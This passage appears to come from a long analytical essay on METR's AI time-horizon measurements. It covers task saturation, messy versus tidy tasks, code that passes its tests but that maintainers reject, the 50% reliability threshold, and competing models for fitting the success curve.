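METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. The pattern would arise if the new short tasks were harder for AI than the old ones of the same length, and the new long tasks were easier. This weakens the argument that a poor choice of tasks shifts every model's horizon by the same factor, because a change meant to improve the suite shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The trend from 2019 did not change, but METR had reused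 the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of testing those models on the new tasks.

### Running out of hard tasks

To find where a model's success curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026, the best models failed few tasks in the suite, which is known as saturation. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Doubling the number of longer tasks in TH1.1 helped at first, lowering the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

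The improvement lasted a few weeks, until METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February. After the March correction to the curve-fitting, the model's horizon was about 12 hours, and Cotra gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as any task in the suite, so it comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the longest task. The two ends of the interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about two years of progress at seven months per doubling. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally and wrote that the suite could barely distinguish between levels of ability in this range.

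On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. This was the last model METR added under TH1.1. Such saturation makes the trend's recent slope as uncertain as its level. If two models pass nearly every task, the gap between their horizons depends on the few tasks that only one of them passes, so a slowdown or speedup would not show clearly.

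METR responded with a new suite, TH2. Kinniment and colleagues introduced it in November, warning in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment. The added length means the best models once again fail some tasks, but it also makes it harder to establish how long the tasks take people.

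At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid for HCAST, timing four successful attempts at a one-month task would cost between $33,000 and $67,000 in wages, before any bonuses or failed attempts. METR was already relying on estimates of how long people would take for most of the longest tasks in TH1.1. It found that most estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, but it could check this only on tasks that somebody had gone on to finish, and the finding may not hold for tasks that take weeks.

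If METR has overestimated how long the longest tasks in TH2 take humans, recent growth will look faster than it was, because earlier models' horizons are based on shorter tasks. Switching to a new suite can have a similar effect even if every human time is right, as it did when GPT-5's estimated horizon rose 55% from TH1 to TH1.1. Comparing models that METR has run on both suites separates progress from a change of tasks.

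## Tidy tasks, messy work and automatic scoring

METR can make its tasks longer without making them more like real jobs. A software engineer at work often starts from a vague request, asks colleagues what they meant, edits code that other people are also changing, and can do lasting damage with one careless command. In TH1 and TH1.1, every task came with written instructions, and a program decided whether the agent had succeeded. Critics argue that success on such tidy tasks is weak evidence of success on messy ones. If AI is worse at messy work but improving at it just as quickly, forecasts that ignore the difference are too early by a fixed amount. The error grows with the length of the forecast if AI is improving more slowly at messy work.

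### What the tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues describe most of the differences between their tasks and real work. A program scores every task, so answers must come in a set form, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgments. No task involves working with other people or competing against them. Few require the agent to ration a scarce resource, and few have heavy penalties for a single mistake, such as losing a chess game because of one blunder. The task environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. METR also chose tasks that need little context.

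METR made some of these choices for practical reasons. If a single mistake ruined a task, more people would fail it, and METR would have to pay for more attempts to measure how long the task takes a human.

The agents' transcripts suggested that the omissions mattered. METR noticed that agents struggled when they got no feedback on their progress and when they had to look for information. It also sorted 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 by cause. In half of them, the model had given up midway or submitted an answer without checking it, often before looking at all the relevant files. Stopping early is a serious problem in a job where the request leaves out much of what matters. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had most often failed by repeating an action that did not work, which o1 rarely did.

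### How much messiness hurts

In the 2025 paper, METR's researchers listed 16 features that they expected to distinguish real work from their tasks and to make tasks harder for AI agents. These included a novel situation, a limited resource, real-time coordination and an origin in real work. The researchers marked each feature as present or absent in every HCAST and RE-Bench task, then added up the marks to give each task a messiness score from 0 to 16.

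The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Longer tasks may also be messier, so METR compared each task's success rate with the rate that the agents' success curves predicted from its length:

excess success = (observed rate − predicted rate) / predicted rate

If the curve predicts a 50% success rate and the agents achieve 40%, the excess success rate is −20%. On HCAST tasks, each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1% lower. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation not explained by task length.

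A task with a messiness score of 8 is nearly five points messier than average. An agent that would succeed half the time on a task of average messiness would succeed about 31% of the time on an equally long task with a score of 8. If the agent's success curve were as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (β of about 0.7), making the average task a little over twice as long would have the same effect.

Extending the straight line to the research paper takes it well outside the data, but gives some idea of how large the effect of messiness may be. The 50% chance of success would fall to 27% for a messiness score of 9 and to 2% for a score of 15. Those drops equal 1.5 and 5.4 doublings of task length, or five to 20 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

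METR then split the tasks into a less messy and a messier group and tracked success rates in each over time. On tasks under an hour long, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from January 2023 onward in both groups. Success rates were lower throughout on the messier tasks, but METR found that they neither plateaued nor improved clearly more slowly.

### Whether METR chose the wrong headline

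Witkin argues that METR should have made the poor results on messy tasks its headline. People read the graph to learn how close AI is to doing their jobs, and the agents did worst on the tasks that most resemble those jobs. A commenter on the essay in Transformer goes further, arguing that METR's graph should not change anyone's views at all.

METR's defenders can answer that messiness shortens the time horizon but does not necessarily change how fast it grows. Readers of a headline about messy tasks would have learned more about what AI could do in March 2025, but less about how fast its abilities were changing.

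But METR's comparison is weak evidence that the slopes are equal. The average task scored 3.2, so a task could land in the messier group while lacking most of the 16 features, and METR was comparing tidy tasks with slightly less tidy ones. Adding up the marks also gives each feature the same weight, although whether a mistake can be undone probably matters more than whether a task came from somebody's real work. Kwa and colleagues write that they designed their checks to detect large differences in trend, so the checks do not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work that would have to be automated to replace a software engineer.

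Percentage points are also an awkward unit for comparing rates of progress. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of a set of tidy tasks and 2% of a set of messy ones, and its horizon then doubles three times on both. With β at 0.7, its success rate rises to 89% on the tidy tasks but only to 14% on the messy ones. The raw scores would suggest that messy work was falling behind, even though the horizons grew equally fast. Equal gains in percentage points, like those METR found, can likewise hide unequal growth in horizons.

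Witkin is right that the graph overstates what AI could do in ordinary jobs, but giving it no weight at all is harder to defend. That would make sense if progress on tidy tasks had nothing to do with progress on messier ones. Performance rose similarly on both groups of tasks, which counts against that, though the range of messiness was narrow.

### Code that passes the tests

METR has since looked more closely at automatic scoring in its *Research Update* (August 2025). An AI agent attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and submitted its work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge into their code or send back. METR scored the submissions with tests that people had written for the original changes. Its staff then read one randomly chosen submission per task and judged whether the project could merge it without meaningful extra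 work.

The agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the tests in 38% of its runs. The reviewers judged that none of the submissions they read were ready to merge. Much of the code worked as intended, but it had too few tests of its own, didn't follow the project's formatting rules or was badly written.

In the earlier study, METR's staff were judging other people's projects, and 18 tasks is a small sample. For a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 problems. The code came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written it.

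Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also slipped in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

After that correction, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the code that passed the tests. The gap stayed about the same when METR used a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready.

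METR converted both sets of scores into time horizons, using the benchmark's own estimates of how long each problem takes a person:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
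| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min | 6 |

A sixfold difference in time horizon, as for Claude Sonnet 4.5, equals 2.6 doublings. It would delay a forecast by about nine months if time horizons double every 3.6 months, or by about a year and a half if they double every seven months.

The table also gives only weak evidence that growth is slower when measured by maintainers' decisions. From the first model to the last, the horizon doubled 3.6 times according to the tests and twice according to the maintainers. But the maintainers' figures would show no growth if the series had ended with GPT-5, released less than two months before Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR estimates that the doubling time based on maintainers' decisions could be anywhere from two months shorter to 158 months longer than the one based on tests. Most problems in SWE-bench Verified are of similar length, so the fitted curves have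 to extend beyond the data to reach 50%.

The scores themselves are only slightly more informative. After the correction for the maintainers' inconsistency, scores based on their judgments rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores based on the tests, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time instead of widening. METR considers it well established that scores are lower when maintainers judge the work, but sees only weak evidence that they grow more slowly, which seems right.

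Even the level is hard to interpret, because human developers revise their code after review comments and try again, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the complaints about style and project standards. The tasks were also small. The original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 comparison, so the two studies cannot show how much agents improved between them.

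The reasons for rejection do show some improvement. Maintainers approved Claude Opus 4's code hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but far more of Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone, whereas 3.7 Sonnet's code more often failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. A yes-or-no merge decision does not show the first of these improvements. The study includes no model from 2026, so the ratio may have changed since.

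Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so a correct solution that works differently may fail. METR checked 27 problems for this and found valid code that the tests had rejected in only one. Such errors are far too rare in SWE-bench Verified to offset the code that passes but should not.

These findings don't give a correction factor for METR's own suite. The sixfold ratio applies to small repairs in established open-source projects. A capture-the-flag contest has no maintainer who must approve the work, and an agent that finds the hidden text has done the whole job. Still, the ratio is a reason for caution about reading a time horizon as the length of work that an employer could use as delivered.

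### Experienced developers with and without AI

METR had also studied the same question in a randomized trial, published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before starting, they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still thought it had saved them 20%.

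METR and other experts had not expected a slowdown, because the best models could then resolve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR thinks the gap between what tests accept and what maintainers accept makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. If half the code that passes its tests still needs work, someone has to find out what is wrong with it, and an expert may be quicker writing it from scratch.

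The trial does not contradict a time horizon of about an hour, because METR's horizons compare agents with people who are new to the code, whereas the trial's developers already knew it. The trial also measured people working with AI, who can lose time waiting for the AI and checking its work even when it eventually succeeds.

By early 2026 the result no longer described current models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, says that newer models speed developers up materially. METR could not say by how much, because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, rather than risk having to work without AI. The remaining tasks were those where AI helped least, so the raw data probably understate the gain. Many developers had also started running several agents at once, so the time they spent on one task no longer measured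 how much work they got done.

In about a year, AI thus went from slowing experts down to speeding them up on real projects with unwritten rules. This is good evidence against the idea that AI is improving only on benchmark tasks. It doesn't show whether progress on such work is as fast as on METR's suite, because the later trial produced no reliable figure to compare with the earlier 19% slowdown.

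### Tasks that call for judgment

A pull request has tests, though they miss a good deal. Some AI research work, such as choosing which question to study next, has no comparable check. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks to judge whether the model might greatly accelerate AI research, one of which was a set of rated conceptual arguments. Kinniment and colleagues extended this work in their November 2026 update.

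In one of the November tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says METR's employees considered none of the evaluation designs useful. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

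The designs could have passed METR's bar and still been useless if the bar was a minimum standard of competence. A design might be sound but not worth running because METR already has something better. Newsroom America does not explain where METR set the bar, so the claim that every design was useless does not show that the models have made no progress. Moving from clearly below a standard to slightly above it in a year is progress, but these descriptions don't provide a rate that can be compared with a doubling time.

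Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and thought it would take much more work to understand how far short they fall. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's records of its own research, agents complete without human help 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If the 46% success rate applies to tasks of about three hours, the 50% horizon on this work is probably between two and three hours. The best models' horizon on METR's suite at the time was about a work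 week, which is around 15 times as long, or four doublings. At the recent pace, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks would be about 14 months behind the horizon on METR's.

That comparison is rough because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents. They probably choose harder tasks as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often.

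Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a harsher conclusion from the same kind of data. Naam finds that, for the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts, so the gap is widening. This is the most direct evidence so far that time horizons on messy work grow more slowly, as well as being shorter.

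The weak point of Naam's comparison is that it covers only four months. That is about one doubling at the recent pace, so the argument depends on whether a noisy estimate roughly doubled between two dates. Naam also derives the METR side of the comparison from the models' scores on ECI, an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, instead of using direct measurements. An 80% threshold is hard to reach on delegated work of any length if, say, one request in five is impossible or too vague to carry out. In that case the horizon could be minutes long and barely move, even while agents were rapidly getting better at everything else.

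### Telling a lag from slower progress

If messy work merely lags, its horizon is always the same fraction of the horizon on tidy tasks. If messy work improves more slowly, the ratio between the two horizons grows. Over a period T, it grows by

T × (1/D_tidy − 1/D_messy)

doublings, where D_tidy and D_messy are the two doubling times. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months on tidy tasks and every eight months on messy ones. In a year the ratio grows by 1.5 doublings, from 6 to 17, for example. Over four months it would only go from 6 to 8.5, which none of the studies so far could have distinguished from noise.

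METR could look for such a change by repeating its merge study with models from 2026. The maintainers would need longer problems than those in SWE-bench Verified, so that the best models still failed often enough for a curve to cross 50% within the data. They would also have to review the older models' attempts at the same problems, since changing the tasks can itself change the ratio. If the ratio stayed near 6 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the latest models, code that maintainers accept would be lagging by a steady amount. A ratio of 20 or 30 for the latest models would mean that the trend on METR's graph is too steep for that kind of work.

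Merged code is a convenient measure of useful output because someone has already accepted it. Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026, and had three AI models estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. But people directed the agents and fixed their mistakes, so the growth could come from better agents, better habits in using them or running more of them at once.

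Evaluation design has no tests to run and no code to merge, but it could still be given a time horizon. METR could give people two hours, two days or two weeks to design an evaluation, mix their designs with those of several generations of models, and have its researchers rate them all without knowing who wrote which. A model's horizon would be the time people need to produce designs as good as its own. If this horizon and the one on tidy tasks both doubled every three or four months, judgment would lag behind coding by a fixed delay. If this horizon took a year to double while the one on tidy tasks doubled three times, a forecast of automated AI research based on the tidy tasks would be too early, and the error would be larger the more doublings the forecast still required.

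## The 50 percent threshold and the fitted success curve

Nearly every horizon so far has used a 50% success rate. An employer who needs 80% or 99% success can rely on AI only for much shorter tasks, and will wait longer for an AI that can do a month's work at that rate. How much longer depends on the success curve's shape away from the 50% point, where METR's data are least informative.

### Why METR uses 50%

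METR chose 50% because it is the easiest threshold to estimate. Near the middle of the curve, an agent passes some tasks and fails others, so every task helps locate the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. At 99%, almost every run succeeds, so the estimate depends on a handful of failures.

Some people online panicked in May 2026 when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that 50% is a low and arbitrary bar, and that the graph does not address reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. He added that a task suite too easy to measure a model's horizon at 50% success can still measure it at 80% or 95%. Epoch AI had argued in 2025 that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or more, and that extending Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve to 99% shrinks its horizon from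 one hour to under a minute.

Marcus is right that an 80% success rate leaves room for improvement, but he goes too far in saying that the graph does not address reliability. Models with longer time horizons usually also have higher success rates on tasks of any fixed length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about half of one-hour tasks. The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, gives an 81% success rate at that length, which still means failing nearly one task in five.

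A reader's comment under Marcus's essay gives the usual defense of the 50% figure, which is that a researcher can run the agent, check the result and throw away the failures, whereas a company that sends the output straight to customers can't. Running an agent is often cheap, and checking its work is often quick. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost. In their small test on METR's own code, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score a submission. Under those conditions, an agent that fails half the time can be well worth using, provided the reviewer can recognize a failure.

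Retrying helps less than one might expect from a 50% success rate. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If it solves the rest half the time, it succeeds on 50% of all these tasks with one attempt, 58% with two, and at most 67% however many attempts it gets. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, seven attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one success.

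Across the suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. The share would be about 60% if the runs were independent and METR's curve were correct. A user who knows which tasks an agent always solves can therefore delegate those tasks with far more than 50% confidence.

### From 12 hours to 20 seconds

METR's curve gives a horizon for any success rate p:

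h(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and the bracket equals 1/4 at 80% success and 1/99 at 99%. β here is for natural logarithms, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it is about 1, compared with 0.7 for base 2. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about a quarter of its 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a flatter curve. With a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, its β is about 0.6. Its 99% horizon is then

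12 hours × (1/99)^(1/0.6) ≈ 20 seconds

Under METR's formula, a model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person 20 seconds or less. The two lengths are 11 doublings apart. If the slope of the fitted curve, β, stays the same and horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length more than three years after the 50% horizon does. If horizons double every seven months, the delay is six and a half years.

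METR reads the 80% horizon off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon rather than measuring it separately. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom cannot move independently. If a model gets better at tasks it rarely solves, the curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on easier tasks.

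### Half-lives and falling failure rates

A different formula gives a very different answer at 99%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human time:

p = 2^(−t/h)

If the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, the 50% horizon is the half-life. This pattern would follow if a task were a chain of steps and an agent could not recover from getting any step wrong. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long.

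From the same 50% horizon of 12 hours, Ord's half-life model gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours. Its 99% horizon is 10 minutes, 30 times as long as the one from METR's formula. But it predicts lower success rates on long tasks, with a 10% chance of success on a 40-hour task, compared with 33% on METR's curve. Ord compared the two models by eye on six agents and judged that they fit about equally well, although his has one fewer adjustable parameter.

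Hamilton (2026) then tried the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive. It adds an exponent to Ord's formula:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. If k is above 1, the rate rises. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and METR's human baseliners had a value of about 0.37. This result persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

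The Weibull curve gives even shorter horizons at high reliability than METR's curve does. When it is drawn through the 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.6, its k is about 0.5 and its 99% horizon is seven seconds. Ord reports a larger gap between the two curves, with the Weibull 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's. The results so far don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fit better for seven AI models and METR's for another seven. Telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

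A k below 1 also does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Ord's original paper raised this problem in a footnote. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, which is high for hard tasks and low for easy ones. As tasks get longer, agents soon fail nearly all the hard ones, and the remaining successes come from easy ones, where extra length reduces success only slightly. The average curve flattens even though the failure rate never falls within any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of this kind can produce any curve of METR's form with β of 1 or less. When Zhao simulated such a mixture, the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53.

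Zhao used repeated runs to test whether the failure rate really falls during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at an equally tricky two-hour task. The curve for two successes should then be the ordinary curve shifted by exactly one doubling of task length. A falling rate would shift it further, and a rising rate less far. Zhao found no model whose 95% interval for the shift was entirely above one doubling. For the five best models in TH1, the interval was entirely below one doubling, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task or that difficulty grows faster than human time.

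That second finding is fragile. It disappears in TH1.1 when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times, and the method assumes that difficulty varies equally at every task length. Still, the evidence that agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on is much weaker than it seemed in February. The failure rate within each task may still be constant, but that would not justify Ord's 10-minute figure for a task picked at random, because the chance of success on such a task depends on the average over hard and easy ones.

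### METR's tests of the curve

In March 2026 METR published its own tests of the fit, prompted by the regularization error it had just corrected. Instead of simply looking for the best match to each agent's results, its software had maximized

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve matches the results, and the β² term penalizes steep curves, so every fitted curve came out a little too flat. This tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models, lengthen those of strong ones, and shorten 80% horizons generally. METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. Opus 4.6, which had entered the chart at 14 and a half hours, dropped to 12.

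In another test, METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and fitted the curve again. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The cause is that the fitting procedure gives more weight to unexpected results. A failure on a task where the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as heavily as a failure where it gave 50%. A few failures on trivial tasks therefore flatten the curve. Because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end, the flatter curve crosses 50% later. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and cross earlier. The change had a large effect on the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the suite.

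METR also tried about a dozen other ways to fit the results. One capped the chance of success at 99.5% because people also fail trivial tasks, perhaps once in 100 or 200 attempts. Others gave less weight to surprising failures or used no fixed formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most results fell within the very wide intervals METR had already published.

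To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this in their own tests, where the shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. METR's figures imply that, with the shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of a little over eight hours and an 80% time horizon of about an hour and a half.

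Working out the 99% horizon for each of these curves shows how much depends on the choice:

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 20 s |
| Weibull curve through the same two points | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 7 s |
| Constant failure rate | 12 h | 3.9 h | 10 min |
| Logistic curve, no failures under 15 minutes | 9 h | just over 2 h | about 5 min |
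| Logistic curve, same slope for all models | 8.3 h | 1 h 35 min | about 2 min |

The 50% horizons are within about half a doubling of one another, which would shift a forecast by two months at the recent pace. The 99% horizons span more than six doublings, which would shift it by almost two years at that pace, or nearly four years at seven months per doubling.

### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

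More runs on the same tasks would not settle which row of the table is right. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, while TH1.1 has only 228 tasks across all lengths. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about three of 300 tasks. On 30 tasks it would usually fail none, and nobody could tell it from an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time. The tasks must be diverse because a narrow set could miss the kind of task that the agent fails at in real use.

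Broken tasks also make a 99% horizon hard to measure. If 2% of the tasks at every length have a faulty scorer or impossible instructions, even a perfect agent scores only 98%, so every model's 99% horizon is zero. The same faults hardly affect a 50% horizon. A 99% horizon would probably also fall among very short tasks, and METR says it is harder to design these tasks and to time people on them.

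Marcus is correct that nobody has data on time horizons at 95% or 99% reliability. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a trend similar to the 50% trend, but it bases this on the 80% horizons, which depend on the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizons.

### Whether the 80% trend has kept pace

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability grew at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%, with the 80% horizons four to six times shorter. Because that ratio is constant, using the 50% horizon in place of the 80% horizon gets the level wrong but not the growth rate. Someone who needs 80% reliability can take the date forecast for 50% and add two or three doubling times.

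The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about ten times its 80% horizon. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled 3.6 times and the 80% horizon only 2.2 times. If that difference is real and continues, a forecast based on the 50% horizon overstates how fast the length of tasks that models can do reliably is growing.

The choice of threshold can shift a forecast by more than two years. Counting from Opus 4.6, a one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings away at 50% and 7.2 at 80%. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches that length a year after the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon instead keeps its slower relative growth rate, it doubles about every six months and reaches that length more than two years after the 50% horizon.

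The evidence for a widening gap is weak, though. Without its failures on tasks under 15 minutes, Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon about a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same ratio, although a similar change might also have lengthened Sonnet's 80% horizon. Noise in the human times also tends to shorten 80% horizons and lengthen the best models' 50% horizons, which makes the gap look wider. The method that predicts best gives every model the same slope, and therefore the same ratio. Its better predictions suggest that METR has too few tasks to estimate each model's slope, so the suite can't show whether the gap is widening.

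The statistical reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. For example, an agent might have an 80% chance of success on a typical task of a given length, but a 35% chance on the harder half of such tasks and a 97% chance on the easier half. Its chance on a task picked at random is then only 66%, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. When the chance on a typical task is 50%, the two effects cancel.

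Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks, so the spread in their difficulty already flattens the curve. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figure describes a typical task, but doubted that it describes a random one either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, using the same definition as Moss, and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent models. The statistician suspected that Moss's horizons were shorter because Moss had counted errors in researchers' time estimates as differences in difficulty.

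The two reanalyses disagree by roughly a factor of 20, or more than four doublings. Assuming steady exponential growth, Moss's model gives a one-month horizon in September 2028 at 50% success and in October 2030 at 80%. If the statistician is right about the level, the delay between the two should be much shorter.

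## Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

METR fits its success curves using the time a task takes humans as the measure of its difficulty. Forecasting requires the stronger assumption that each doubling of human time adds about the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Otherwise, how long a horizon took to grow from one hour to two would be little help in predicting how long it will take to grow from one week to two. Some critics doubt that human time measures difficulty at all. Nguyen and Fithian accept that it generally does, but they found a range of task lengths in METR's data where the difficulty added by each doubling is clearly unequal.

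### Canals, songs and information theory

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an online essay from 2025, argues that comparing the difficulty of tasks by how long they took makes no sense, because tasks are hard in different ways. Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but the essay rejects the idea that Amundsen's feat was therefore three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel takes enormous physical effort, getting Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine takes persuasion, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism takes new ideas. The essay also doubts that a time horizon could describe what set Isaac Newton or James Watt apart from other people, and it distrusts a measure of AI that does not work for humans.

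The essay's argument about extrapolation matters more for forecasts. Software engineering includes both making a web page and inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and nobody knows how well progress on the first kind of task predicts progress on the second. The author compares METR's forecast to predicting the Moon landing from how well Stone Age people paddled canoes. Canoes were bound to come before spacecraft, but nobody could have used improvements in canoes to predict when the landing would happen.

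Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), praised METR's tasks but called the vertical axis of its chart arbitrary. They point out that the time people need to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length. They also see no sensible way to place songwriting on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade. METR had put GPT-4's horizon at four minutes, but Marcus and Davis argue that one could assemble a reasonable set of tasks averaging 30 seconds, or one averaging 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of either set right. The AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji told *MIT Technology Review* that a task that takes longer is not necessarily harder.

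### METR's definition of a task

METR's definition of a task excludes some of these examples. METR does not count work as one long task if people could easily split it up, such as a thousand separate math problems or a search through ten million words of text for a few hidden facts. This also excludes counting the words in a long passage, since ten people could each count a tenth of it, and digging the canal, since many people could share the work. But the definition does not exclude the work of Shannon and Amundsen, which was much harder to divide, or the Cohen example.

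David Rein, a co-author of METR's 2025 paper, defended the use of human time more fully in September 2025 on episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. By then, models could solve olympiad math problems that very few people can, yet they often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein wanted a measure that would capture what they lacked. METR therefore tries to exclude expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

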